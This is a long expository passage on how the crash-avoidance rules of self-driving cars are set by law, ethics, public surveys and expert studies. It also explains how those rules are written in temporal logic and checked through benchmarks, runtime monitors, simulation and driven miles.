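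The more important gap is that neither law determines whether a car may hit one person to save five. Kirchmair thinks the German Act falls short as a model for other countries because it doesn't address such questions. He argues that states' duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives minimising harm a prominent role, perhaps even where that means offsetting lives against one another. The commission had rejected offsetting, and without a legal rule, manufacturers are left to choose between the two views.

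### Drafting the requirement

Suppose a team is writing this principle into the specification for a new robotaxi. The lawyer first finds out which rules bind the company. The EU regulation applies if the car needs EU approval, and the German statute applies on German roads. The commission's report isn't binding, although a court might consult it to find out what lawmakers meant. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) is guidance rather than law, but it may help her with unclear clauses.

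The first draft of the rule is "If a collision is unavoidable, hit property rather than a person." The ethicist tests it on hard cases, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out and the car can miss her only by hitting a parked van. The van is property, but its driver may be inside. The computer scientist points out that the car often can't tell whether the van is occupied, because its cameras may not see through reflections on the windscreen and its software labels the van a vehicle either way.

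In the second draft, the car therefore treats every vehicle as occupied and must compare the risk to the pedestrian with the risk to anyone who may be in the van. The ethicist sees a case for hitting the van if its bodywork would protect anyone inside, since the choice depends on how much danger each person is in and nobody's life counts for less. Lawlor would object that a person in a parked van is in a safe space. The team decides to allow the manoeuvre only if the added risk to anyone in the van stays below a fixed limit.

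The lawyer then finds a gap in both laws, which ban weighting by personal characteristics when there is an unavoidable risk to human *life*. A narrow reading would let a car favour a young pedestrian over an old one whenever the impact was too slow to kill either. The ethicist can think of no reason to permit that, so the third draft extends the ban to all injuries.

Finally, the computer scientist asks what "before property" means. If any risk to a person outweighs any damage to property, an empty robotaxi would have to crash into a wall to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise. Rulebooks have the same problem with tiny breaches. The usual remedy is a threshold, but the lawyer can't find one in either law.

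After these rounds, the requirement might read:

1. The planner treats every vehicle as occupied.
2. It estimates the risk to each person from the speed and angle of the impact and from whether a vehicle surrounds them. It receives no estimate of age, sex, health or social status.
3. It does not steer towards anyone outside its path unless the added risk to them is below limit A.
4. It considers damage to objects only when the risks to people on two trajectories differ by less than limit B.

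An engineer can work with this, but limits A and B still need values. Choosing them is a moral decision, and the team has no authority to make it for everyone on the road. The EU regulation's clauses on human life contain no numbers, although other parts of it do. For example, a car carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure.

### Is "cyclist" a personal feature?

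The second item on the list depends on what counts as personal. Age and sex clearly do, but "cyclist" is less obvious. The planner needs that label to predict a rider's path. The label also indicates that the rider has no bodywork around her, and the EU regulation recommends taking road users' vulnerability into account. She stops being a cyclist when she gets off the bike, so the label seems to describe her way of travelling rather than a personal characteristic.

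That distinction fails for a wheelchair user. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users a car might have to detect, along with bicycles and scooters. But people usually need wheelchairs because of their physical constitution, one of the grounds the German commission ruled out. If engineers removed the wheelchair label to comply, the car would predict a wheelchair user's path less accurately, since she can't jump sideways as a pedestrian might.

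Restricting what the planner does with a label makes more sense than banning the label. For example, the car should be able to use the label "child-sized" to predict that someone may run into the road, and to slow down sooner, but not to count a child's life for more than an adult's, even if many people want it to.

Estimating injuries falls between these two uses. If a small child is more likely to die than an adult at the same impact speed, a planner that minimises expected deaths will hit the adult rather than the child, just as it would hit the motorcyclist with the helmet. A lawyer could defend the estimate as attention to vulnerability or attack it as weighting by age, and the EU text supports both readings. Like Geisslinger and colleagues, the team leaves such differences out of its harm estimate, so the car clearly complies with the ban.

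A requirement can also account for people's size without ranking them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules for cars that park themselves and left the clauses on human life unchanged. These cars must keep a safe distance from everything around them. The distance is based on the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to, so everybody gets the margin designed for the smallest person.

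However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, and the definition covers only people the car can detect. It would exclude a crawling toddler whom the sensors miss. An approval authority could refuse to accept such a car, but a minimum size in centimetres would be harder to evade.

Engineers also need data on personal features to check whether their car treats people equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that unequal treatment can stay hidden unless they break down test results by characteristics such as skin tone or body size. Hölzer is a doctoral researcher at Hamburg University of Technology who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. If a company thought the legal ban also covered test data, it could no longer tell which people its car was failing to detect. The requirement therefore has to exclude these features from the planner's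 decisions but include them in the test report.

### What happens when one discipline works alone

An engineer can settle a moral question without noticing it, for example by choosing how sure the software must be that a shape is a person before the car reacts. Hölzer points out that small people are harder for sensors to detect. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, a car recognises an adult from 30 metres away but a small child from only 15 metres. At 50 km/h, it stops for the adult with about 11 metres to spare but hits the child at 29 km/h.

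That software contains no reference to age, but the engineer who picked the threshold decided how much extra danger children should bear to reduce false alarms. Better sensors and more training images of children would reduce the difference, but Hölzer doubts that engineers can remove it completely. He wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

Lawyers working alone can write rules that a computer cannot apply. Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair make this argument about German and EU law in a paper discussed at a seminar held by the Swedish traffic-safety centre SAFER, *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They say that legislators wrote the rules for human readers, who can interpret an abstract phrase, while a car's planning software works with probabilities and incomplete measurements. Translating the rules into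 code involves so many choices that, in their view, the law does not meaningfully limit what the cars do.

This criticism goes too far when applied to the ban on personal characteristics, which clearly rules out a planner that takes age as an input and spares the young. But it is fair about the phrase "the highest priority", because a manufacturer could privately set limit B almost anywhere and claim to comply.

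Philosophers tend to assume knowledge that the car doesn't have. Paulo and Kirchmair's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) includes a case in which the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to direct a tiny self-driving car carrying one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair judge this impermissible, although they would allow a car to swerve towards a smaller group. The case helps separate two kinds of killing, but it assumes somebody knows that the five will die, that the small car will stop the empty one, and that nothing else will.

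In his review of the book, Hölzer objects that it relies on the industry's promises. It assumes that each car will know the traffic situation along its whole route, well beyond the range of its sensors. Hölzer calls it a fallacy to think that a car which drives itself in one operational design domain will do so in all of them. Like Davnall, he also says that cars can't reliably determine people's personal characteristics or always count people correctly.

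Paulo and Kirchmair defend simplified cases as a laboratory where a philosopher can study one moral question without distractions. That is a good defence of the ethicist's part of the work. The lunch break in the parked van is also an invented case, and it exposed a real fault in the first draft. But the defence doesn't justify putting the philosopher's answer straight into a specification. Hölzer notices that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when defending the trolley problem, then insist that "probabilities matter" when their book turns to policy.

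Their dialogue has two characters, a principled philosopher called Principia and an empirically minded one called Skeptico. Hölzer adds an engineer, Technico, who asks how each proposal would work in a real car. D'Amato and colleagues present three rules that Ford's engineers developed with philosophers and lawyers from the start. Such a mixed team still can't decide by itself how much risk the public should accept, so many authors want to ask the public directly.

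### Forty million answers

The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 scenarios. One was random, and the other 12 tested the effect of sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives, with two scenarios for each. The characters included doctors, executives, criminals, homeless people, pregnant women, dogs and cats.

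People in 233 countries and territories gave 40 million answers. Across the world, they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The researchers found three broad clusters of countries. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many countries in East Asia. In the Southern cluster, which included Latin America, people were more inclined to spare women and people of higher status.

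These answers make poor requirements, partly because many would be illegal. Section 1e and the EU regulation both rule out the preference for the young, which was the third strongest in the survey. A car also couldn't apply the answers, since it can't recognise an executive or be sure how many people would die. The visitors were also volunteers who had found the website, and Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for the researchers to identify an African cluster.

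The format influenced the answers too. Visitors had to choose a victim and could not say that the car should treat both sides equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants. Hölzer reports that the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and that 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. The preference for saving people who obey the traffic rules remained stronger, at 53.1%.

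The evidence on the preference for saving more lives is less clear. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that this preference may be the most important finding in their book, and report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still held it when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks the figures are reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% wanting to save more lives. He presents this as a possible misreading that needs clarifying. If he is right, most participants in that study rejected offsetting, as the German commission did.

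Designers can still use the Moral Machine to see where people are likely to object to a rule. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists who worked on it, has said that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy.

### Combining opinion, theory and rights

Paulo and Kirchmair agree that nobody should copy survey results into law. They adapt a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which Julian Savulescu and two co-authors developed for controversial technologies. Under this method, a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits established moral theories. Before counting preferences, researchers filter out those that result from bias or a badly designed question. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

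They apply it to age as follows:

- Public preferences are split. The Moral Machine favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment.
- Moral theories are split too. Kant's ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian might save the young because they have more years to live.
- Human rights law contains a duty not to discriminate, which in most jurisdictions covers age. The tie-breaker therefore favours ignoring age.

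The result matches section 1e, and someone could use the method to reach it without already being sure of the answer. Hölzer finds the procedure too loose because it adds up opinion and theory without explaining how each should be used to revise the other. He also suspects that the right to equality mostly repeats what Kantian ethics already contributes.

The method is more useful for ruling out options than for setting exact numbers. It can exclude weighting by age, but it can't determine whether limit A should be one in a thousand or one in a million, since people's rights and most moral theories are compatible with a range of numbers. Hölzer similarly says that the tie-breaker may leave several acceptable policies.

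He would also check whether the surveys were realistic. A researcher could ask whether a car should cross a solid line if this removes a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian but creates a 0.1% chance of hitting a cyclist. The answers would be more relevant to limit A than any choice between a doctor and a criminal, provided that participants understood such small probabilities.

### A goal set by government

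Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, propose that governments decide how self-driving cars score possible outcomes. The team comes from a road-safety consultancy, two universities, Jaguar Land Rover and the Dutch research organisation TNO. A public body would consult citizens and interested groups, then define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad each outcome is. Manufacturers would build software that aims for the highest score. The function could differ between regions, and governments could update it as they learn from experience.

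Reed and colleagues start with the limits of traffic rules. Human drivers use discretion, for example when they edge through a red light to let an ambulance pass, and so do police when they decide whom to charge. A self-driving car records every time it exceeds a speed limit, and a programmer can't foresee every situation in which breaking a rule would be safer. Reed and colleagues examine two such cases, speeding and mounting the pavement, and conclude that writing new traffic rules for automated cars would not be enough either.

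They don't think engineers can avoid the problem by training a car on examples of good driving. Crashes are rare, so no collection of examples will contain enough of them. The car also wouldn't learn why drivers acted as they did, so it would have no principle to apply in a new situation. After a crash, the manufacturer might be unable to explain to a court what the software had done.

The main attraction of a public goal function is that it would take the choice of limits A and B away from individual companies. But it has to give priority to human life, and a simple weighted sum doesn't. Suppose the function counts a death as €10 million and a damaged car as €1,000. A 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone then counts as only €500, so the car would take that chance to avoid the damage. Governments would have to rank lives above property within the function, with a threshold like limit B,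 or admit that the priority is not absolute.

The proposal also conflicts more directly with section 1e. Under the German law, if a car can continue its trip only by breaking traffic rules, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. Read literally, the law requires a car facing a fallen branch on a road with a solid centre line to stop and wait. A car that followed Reed and colleagues' function would cross the line if that was safer.

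The ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists recognise that a car which breaks rules may be harder to predict. They cite a study by Goodall in which automated cars were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions. Their scheme would also let manufacturers differentiate cars by "brand values". That seems harmless for comfort, but pedestrians shouldn't have to know a car's brand to predict how it will behave.

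### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Experts give better-informed answers than the public, but they don't necessarily agree. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. They found the first participants through their professional networks and the rest through referrals. The paper mentions seven countries, but its table of participants lists four, with seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel. The experts specialised in fields including motion planning, safety, ethics, psychology and law.

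The interviewers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local customs. They assigned each reason to one or more of four levels: moral norms, trip planning, individual manoeuvres, and the control of brakes and steering. They also recorded whose reason it was, such as a lawmaker's, a designer's or a passenger's.

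The fairness category shows why a principle needs careful drafting. One expert wanted the car to treat everyone equally, whatever their wealth or social identity, while another wanted it to protect vulnerable road users in particular. Both views count as fairness, but they conflict when the car has to estimate a child's injuries.

The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a slow cyclist. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Several experts said the car should cross the line. Only one, the only participant with a background in the law on automated vehicles, said explicitly that it should stay behind the cyclist. One lawyer is too few to show how lawyers think, but a team without her might not have heard the objection. Under the three rules of D'Amato and colleagues, the car would also stay behind the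 cyclist, because no collision is imminent.

Experts cited minimising risk as a reason for opposite actions. Some thought it meant following the cyclist, since overtaking is dangerous. Others thought it meant overtaking, since a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it and puts pressure on the cyclist. If a specification required only that cars minimise risk, two competent engineers could therefore build cars that behaved differently.

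Suryana and colleagues used these answers to develop a framework in which local law, the car's abilities, the traffic and people's values determine which reasons arise. The car balances those reasons to choose its behaviour. Safety always comes first, then efficiency and comfort, and the car may depart from traffic law when strict compliance would undermine more important values.

The framework is intended for everyday driving, when the car has time to weigh reasons, and would help little in the last second before a crash. It also rests partly on predictions, because the experts were asked mainly what the people on the road in the video would do, though some volunteered what the car ought to do. No regulators or insurers took part, and Suryana and colleagues suggest including them in later work.

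### What the UN and British rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers when a car may swerve in an emergency in more detail than the EU clauses do. It applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. According to Hölzer, such a car may swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for the passengers and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

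These conditions are close to Lawlor's rule, and a car that never swerves would also satisfy them. But "unmanageably" still has to be defined by a number. Suppose the car has slowed to 60 km/h on a motorway, and a driver in the next lane is approaching at 120 km/h and takes one second to react. The car must leave her a gap of about 63 metres if she can be expected to brake at 3 m/s², or about 40 metres if she can be expected to brake at 6 m/s².

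Hölzer concludes from the UN regulation and section 1e that a car must brake by default in a crash, because it may swerve only when it can foresee the result well enough. His employer, Mercedes-Benz, has a stake in this conclusion, since it received one of the first approvals under Regulation 157 and a car that brakes in its lane is easier to build and to defend in court. His argument, like Davnall's similar one, is more convincing against leaving the road than against moving into an empty, paved lane. The EU regulation for fully automated cars lists both braking and evasive steering without making either the default.

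A robotaxi can't depend on a person staying ready to take over. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that its system is safe enough for the conditions it will drive in. This approach suits many kinds of vehicle, but it lets the manufacturer propose much of the definition of "safe enough", which the authorities then judge.

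Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without them. The Act does not specify whom a car should spare if it cannot avoid harming someone.

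The phrase resembles one in existing British law. As Reed and colleagues explain, a driver is careless if his driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A judge or jury can apply that standard to one person after one crash. For a self-driving car, someone has to decide in advance how quickly this imaginary driver reacts and how hard he brakes. They also have to decide how fast he would have driven past the queue of vehicles in Santa Monica, which Waymo and Koopman disagree about.

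## Writing rules in code and checking that the car obeys them

A planner applies its rules several times a second, so engineers must turn each rule, including a standard such as "careful and competent" driving, into conditions that software can evaluate. Lawlor's version of the braking rule looks easy to convert because it fits into one sentence: the car must not leave its lane unless it has to do so to avoid a collision and the space is clear.

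### One sentence in temporal logic

Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. A first attempt might be:

G ( outside lane → ( necessary ∧ clear ) )

G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment of the drive. The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The car may therefore be outside its lane only while this is necessary and the space is clear.

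This version is flawed because a car that successfully swerves around a pedestrian still breaks the rule. Once the car is past her, it can no longer hit her, so "necessary" becomes false while the car is still outside its lane.

Engineers can avoid this by applying the conditions only at the moment the car leaves its lane. But then nothing makes it come back, so they also need a deadline:

G ( leaves lane → ( necessary ∧ clear ∧ F≤10s in lane ) )

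F means "eventually", and its subscript limits this to the next 10 seconds. Temporal logic with time limits and measured quantities, such as speed and distance, is called signal temporal logic.

The formula permits swerving but never requires it. A parked car satisfies it, as does a car that always stays in its lane, because the "if" part is never true. Héder's car, which never swerves, would therefore pass a test written for Lawlor's. Engineers who want the car to use an empty lane need a second formula that requires it to avoid collisions when it can.

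### What counts as necessary and clear

So far, "necessary" and "clear" are only labels. The simplest definition of "necessary" is that the car can't stop before it reaches the hazard:

necessary = distance to hazard < stopping distance

Suppose a pedestrian is 21 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car takes half a second to start braking. If the engineers assume that it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 19 metres to stop and isn't allowed to leave its lane, but if they assume 6 m/s², it needs 23 metres and is allowed to leave its lane. In RSS, assuming weak brakes is cautious because it lengthens the gap to the car in front, whereas here it gives the car more freedom to swerve.

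The definition also leaves out how the emergency arose. A car that can't stop in time because it approached too fast is still allowed to leave its lane. Engineers also need a probability threshold here, as they do for emergency braking.

Formulas of this kind describe one trajectory at a time, but whether a maneuver is necessary depends on the other trajectories the car could have taken. The stopping formula stands in for that comparison, but it overlooks options such as squeezing past within the lane. A planner could check all its candidate trajectories instead, but then a swerve might count as necessary only because the planner had generated too few alternatives.

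A definition of "clear" might be:

clear = G≤4s ( distance to everyone except the hazard > 5 m )

The exception is essential, because without it the car could never pass close to the pedestrian it is trying to avoid. The length of the time limit also matters. If an oncoming vehicle is 100 metres away and both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, they meet after 3.6 seconds, so the lane is not clear under the 4-second limit. Under a 3-second limit it would be clear, because the vehicles would still be about 17 metres apart after 3 seconds. The shorter limit is safe only if the car is back in its lane by then.

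"Distance to everyone" can only mean distance to everyone the software has detected, so the space behind a parked van counts as clear because the sensors can't see into it. The engineers could require the sensors to confirm that a space is empty, but then the car could use such spaces less often.

The benchmark *ScenicRules* describes two real manoeuvres where these definitions determine whether the car obeyed the rule. In Austin, a scooter rider fell out of the bike lane in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The car obeyed the rule if it had no room to stop and the next lane was clear for long enough. In the other, a self-driving Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. That breaks the rule even if the lane was empty, unless the engineers count driving through a puddle as a collision.

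Signal temporal logic can also measure how badly a car breaks a rule. The score for a condition such as "distance > 5 m" is the distance minus 5. G takes the lowest score over time, F takes the highest, and ∧ takes the lower of the two scores it joins. Under G, if the closest the car gets to a bystander is 7 metres, the score is +2, and if it is 4 metres, the score is −1. But when ∧ joins a distance to a time, it compares metres with seconds, so switching to milliseconds could change the result. Designers have to choose a common scale first, as they do for rules of equal rank in a rulebook.

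### Exceptions and open terms in Dutch traffic law

Real traffic law contains many more exceptions than this one sentence. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken works through the Dutch traffic rules to see how many a computer could apply. He finds them better suited to formal treatment than most law because they are fairly few and stable and mostly describe concrete behaviour.

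Many of the conflicts between Dutch rules have a fixed solution. Drivers must keep as far right as possible, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and an instruction from a police officer overrides both. Prakken suggests writing the rules down with their priorities and having software convert these into explicit exceptions:

- A driver keeps right unless an exception applies.
- An exception applies if there is a traffic jam on a motorway, or if an officer orders something else, and so on.

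Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic, and it overrides every more specific rule, including the rule to keep right. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which keeping right would be dangerous. A program that uses logic can apply an exception that programmers have written down, but it can't identify a new situation that calls for one.

The Dutch rules also contain open terms. For example, a driver may pass a yellow light if he is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". Prakken points out that engineers don't need the full legal meaning of such a phrase, only a policy that complies with it. They could have the car stop whenever it can do so by braking at less than, say, 4 m/s². This is good advice as long as the policy doesn't make the car drive too cautiously. Police in California stopped a Google test car that was holding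 up a queue by driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, which under Dutch law would breach Article 5.

In a Dutch case that closely fits the lane rule, a roe deer ran out of a forest at night, and a driver swerved into the left lane and hit another car. According to Prakken's source, the Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself. Under the formula, the same swerve would be a violation because the lane was not clear, and Lawlor would agree.

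Prakken thinks such cases deserve less attention than anticipation, since that is where the Dutch courts put the emphasis. Owners of motor vehicles are liable for almost any collision with a child under 14, even one who runs out carelessly. Another Dutch rule requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, which looks easy to formalise:

G ( stopping distance ≤ visible clear distance )

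Someone still has to decide whether an empty lane next to a queue of stopped vehicles, like the one in Santa Monica, counts as clear when a child could run into it from the side.

Engineers can try to make a car obey the law in three ways, which Prakken calls regimentation, reasoning and training. Under regimentation, they build the car so that it cannot break the rules and verify this before it drives. They can do so, for instance, by model checking, in which software examines every state that a model of the car can reach. Regimentation offers the strongest guarantee, but nobody can model every situation on an open road. With reasoning, the car works out what the law requires while it drives, so it can handle combinations of rules that nobody foresaw, provided it classifies the situation correctly. With training, the car learns from examples, and engineers can only test whether it learned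 the right thing. Prakken argues that all three approaches need a formal version of the law, because whether behaviour is lawful usually depends on several rules and their priorities.

### How much the wording changes

*ScenicRules* measures how much the wording of rules matters. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Iowa State University collected 19 driving rules from earlier research and wrote each as a formula with a violation score. They then compared this rulebook with an existing dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic situations.

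The rulebook matched people's preferences in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such choices, reached 82.3%. Neither could have done much better, because the typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

The developers then reworded some rules. The original rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the car's whole outline. When they applied it only to the car's centre point, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs differently, and agreement fell by about two percentage points. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the new wording lets the wheels on one side go 90 centimetres over the line before it counts as a violation. The lane rule involves the same choice, because someone has to define "leaves lane".

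Another change redefined which vehicles count as in front of the car and which count as beside it. The original definition uses the car's future path, and the alternative uses the direction the car is facing. This altered only 23 preferences, and agreement rose slightly, but in 251 cases a different rule settled the choice. Engineers who checked only the car's decisions would miss most of these differences, which could lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

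In one situation, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the rulebook, the car would change lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted it to keep its course rather than manoeuvre abruptly, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. This lends some support to the view that cars should stay in lane, but it is only one situation, and the people judging it were not in danger themselves. When the developers chose the best order of rules for each situation separately, agreement rose to about 86%. They seem to have measured this on the same choices they used to pick the order, so part of the gain may not carry over to new situations.

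### Rules for planners that learn from data

Engineers can trace a decision through formulas like these, but a neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory contains no explicit rule about leaving the lane. Engineers can impose the rule during training, between the network's output and the final choice of trajectory, or in separate software that runs while the car drives.

During training, the network earns points for progress and loses points for breaking the rule. Suppose overtaking a slow cyclist earns 5 points for the time saved, with a 2% chance that the lane turns out not to be clear. If the penalty for overtaking in that case is 100 points, the expected penalty is 2, so the network learns to overtake. If the engineers raise the penalty to 1,000, the expected penalty is 20 and the network learns to wait. But it will still overtake when the chance falls to 0.4%, because the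 expected penalty is then 4.

A larger penalty therefore makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. It also teaches the network nothing about situations missing from its training. Li and Okhrin's system, which learns to keep its total risk to others below a limit, has the same weakness on streets unlike those it was trained on.

A filter gives a firmer guarantee. If the network proposes 200 trajectories and 30 of them break the lane rule, the filter deletes those 30 and the car takes the best of the rest. The chosen trajectory is certain to satisfy the formula if the predictions about other people are right. In a dilemma, however, the filter may delete all 200, and the car needs a fallback such as braking in its lane. The fallback then determines what the car does in the very emergencies people wrote the rule for.

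A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the planner's output against fixed rules as the car drives, and can override it. Suppose the monitor permits each step only if the car could still stop afterwards before reaching anything it has detected. A car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop and covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If a stationary object is 20 metres ahead and the planner's next step is to continue at the same speed for a tenth of a second, the car would have only 18.6 metres left, so the monitor brakes immediately. A car that starts with enough room to stop therefore always keeps enough, regardless of how the network reached its decision, as with the backup plan of Cai and colleagues.

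The guarantee fails when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, because the car never had enough room to stop. The monitor can only brake to reduce the speed of impact.

A monitor can test the lane rule's "necessary" and "clear" conditions before the car crosses the line, but it can't check whether the car returns within 10 seconds until the car does so or the time runs out. One solution is to require the planner to submit a complete trajectory, including the return, before the monitor lets the car leave the lane.

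A monitor that relies on the planner's list of objects repeats any mistakes in that list, so in the Tempe crash it would have let the car keep driving. Giving the monitor its own sensors helps, but those sensors can cause false alarms.

### Two planners and 19 rules

*ScenicRules* tested one conventional and one learned planner in simulation. The conventional planner follows a given path and corrects any deviation from it. The learned planner was trained by trial and error in a driving simulator, using a standard method called proximal policy optimization.

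The benchmark has 200 ordinary traffic scenarios. Half involve two other vehicles, and the other half add a pedestrian. The developers chose them from several thousand combinations so that each one they left out would closely resemble one they kept. The benchmark also has 27 near-accident scenarios, which the developers based on collision reports that companies had filed with California's DMV. A language model turned summaries of these reports into simulation programs, which usually needed only minor corrections by hand.

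The developers ran each scenario 30 times with different speeds, distances and braking forces. After each run, their software used the result to look for values that would make the planner break more important rules.

| Scenarios | Planner | Runs with at least one violation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Conventional | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
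| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | Conventional | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Conventional | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Conventional | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

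The error ranges from 0, if the planner breaks no rules, to 1, if it breaks all of them, and breaking a higher-ranked rule adds more to it. The learned planner did worse than the conventional one in ordinary traffic but better in near-accidents, possibly because the conventional planner follows a fixed path and can do little to avoid a collision.

The percentages are a poor measure of how dangerous the planners are. The 19 rules include comfort and staying near the centre of the lane, so a jerky stop counts as a violation. The error depends only on which rules the planner breaks, not how badly, so brushing a car at walking pace counts the same as hitting one at full speed. Both planners are also much simpler than the software in a commercial robotaxi.

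In one scenario, the car drives straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left in front of it. In one run, the car failed to yield and hit the other vehicle. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision but left the road, crossed to the wrong side and left its lane. *ScenicRules* counts the swerve as a violation of lane keeping because that rule has no exceptions. Instead of adding an exception, it ranks avoiding a collision above staying in lane.

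### Why clean miles prove little about emergencies

Engineers could skip simulation and wait to see how the car copes on the road, but serious emergencies are too rare. Suppose the car fails in each emergency with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n emergencies in a row without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, statisticians ask when this chance drops to 5%:

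(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 emergencies without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 300 without a failure. If the car fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n.

Each emergency counts as one trial. If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, with an empty lane alongside, once in every million miles, then a million miles of driving provides one trial of that emergency on average.

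| Failure rate to rule out | Emergencies without a failure | Miles of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 30 million |
| Above 1% | 300 | 300 million |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 billion |

Waymo has logged 400 million kilometres, or about 250 million miles. On these assumptions, even a perfect record over that distance could not rule out a 1% failure rate in emergencies of this kind.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the car stays the same. A power cut that confuses a hundred cars is closer to one trial than to a hundred. When a company changes its software, miles driven with the old version may no longer be good evidence. Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after an update in August 2025 that changed only their predictions, so miles driven before the update could not have revealed the problem.

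### Simulation, track tests and proof

A simulator can provide the missing trials quickly. At the 20 seconds per run that *ScenicRules* reports, 3,000 emergencies take about 17 hours on one computer. But if the car passes them all, that puts an upper limit on its failure rate only in simulation. The limit applies to the street only if the simulated pedestrians, sensors and tyres behave like real ones. A search for failures, like the one in that benchmark, finds faults much sooner than random sampling, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it deliberately picks difficult values and its runs are therefore neither independent nor typical.

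A track test uses real brakes, tyres and sensors, but the pedestrian is a dummy on a rail that doesn't hesitate or jump back. Each run takes time to set up, and 30 runs without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for the speed, distance and weather tested. Track tests are therefore better for checking a simulation's assumptions, such as how quickly brake pressure builds up, than for estimating how often a car fails.

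A proof covers every case, including ones nobody thought to test, but only inside a mathematical model. The RSS proof holds if other drivers never brake harder than assumed and the sensors measure distances correctly. If a real car hits someone despite the proof, either an assumption was false or the software didn't match the model, and engineers have to run tests to find out which. They usually find it easier to prove something about a short monitor than about a network with millions of parameters, which is another reason to pair the two.

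NHTSA (2019) asked how to check cars without steering wheels or pedals against federal standards. The options it listed included simulation, the manufacturer's technical documents and tests on a similar vehicle with human controls. Testing a similar vehicle assumes that the two vehicles respond in the same way.

### Two thirds fewer crashes

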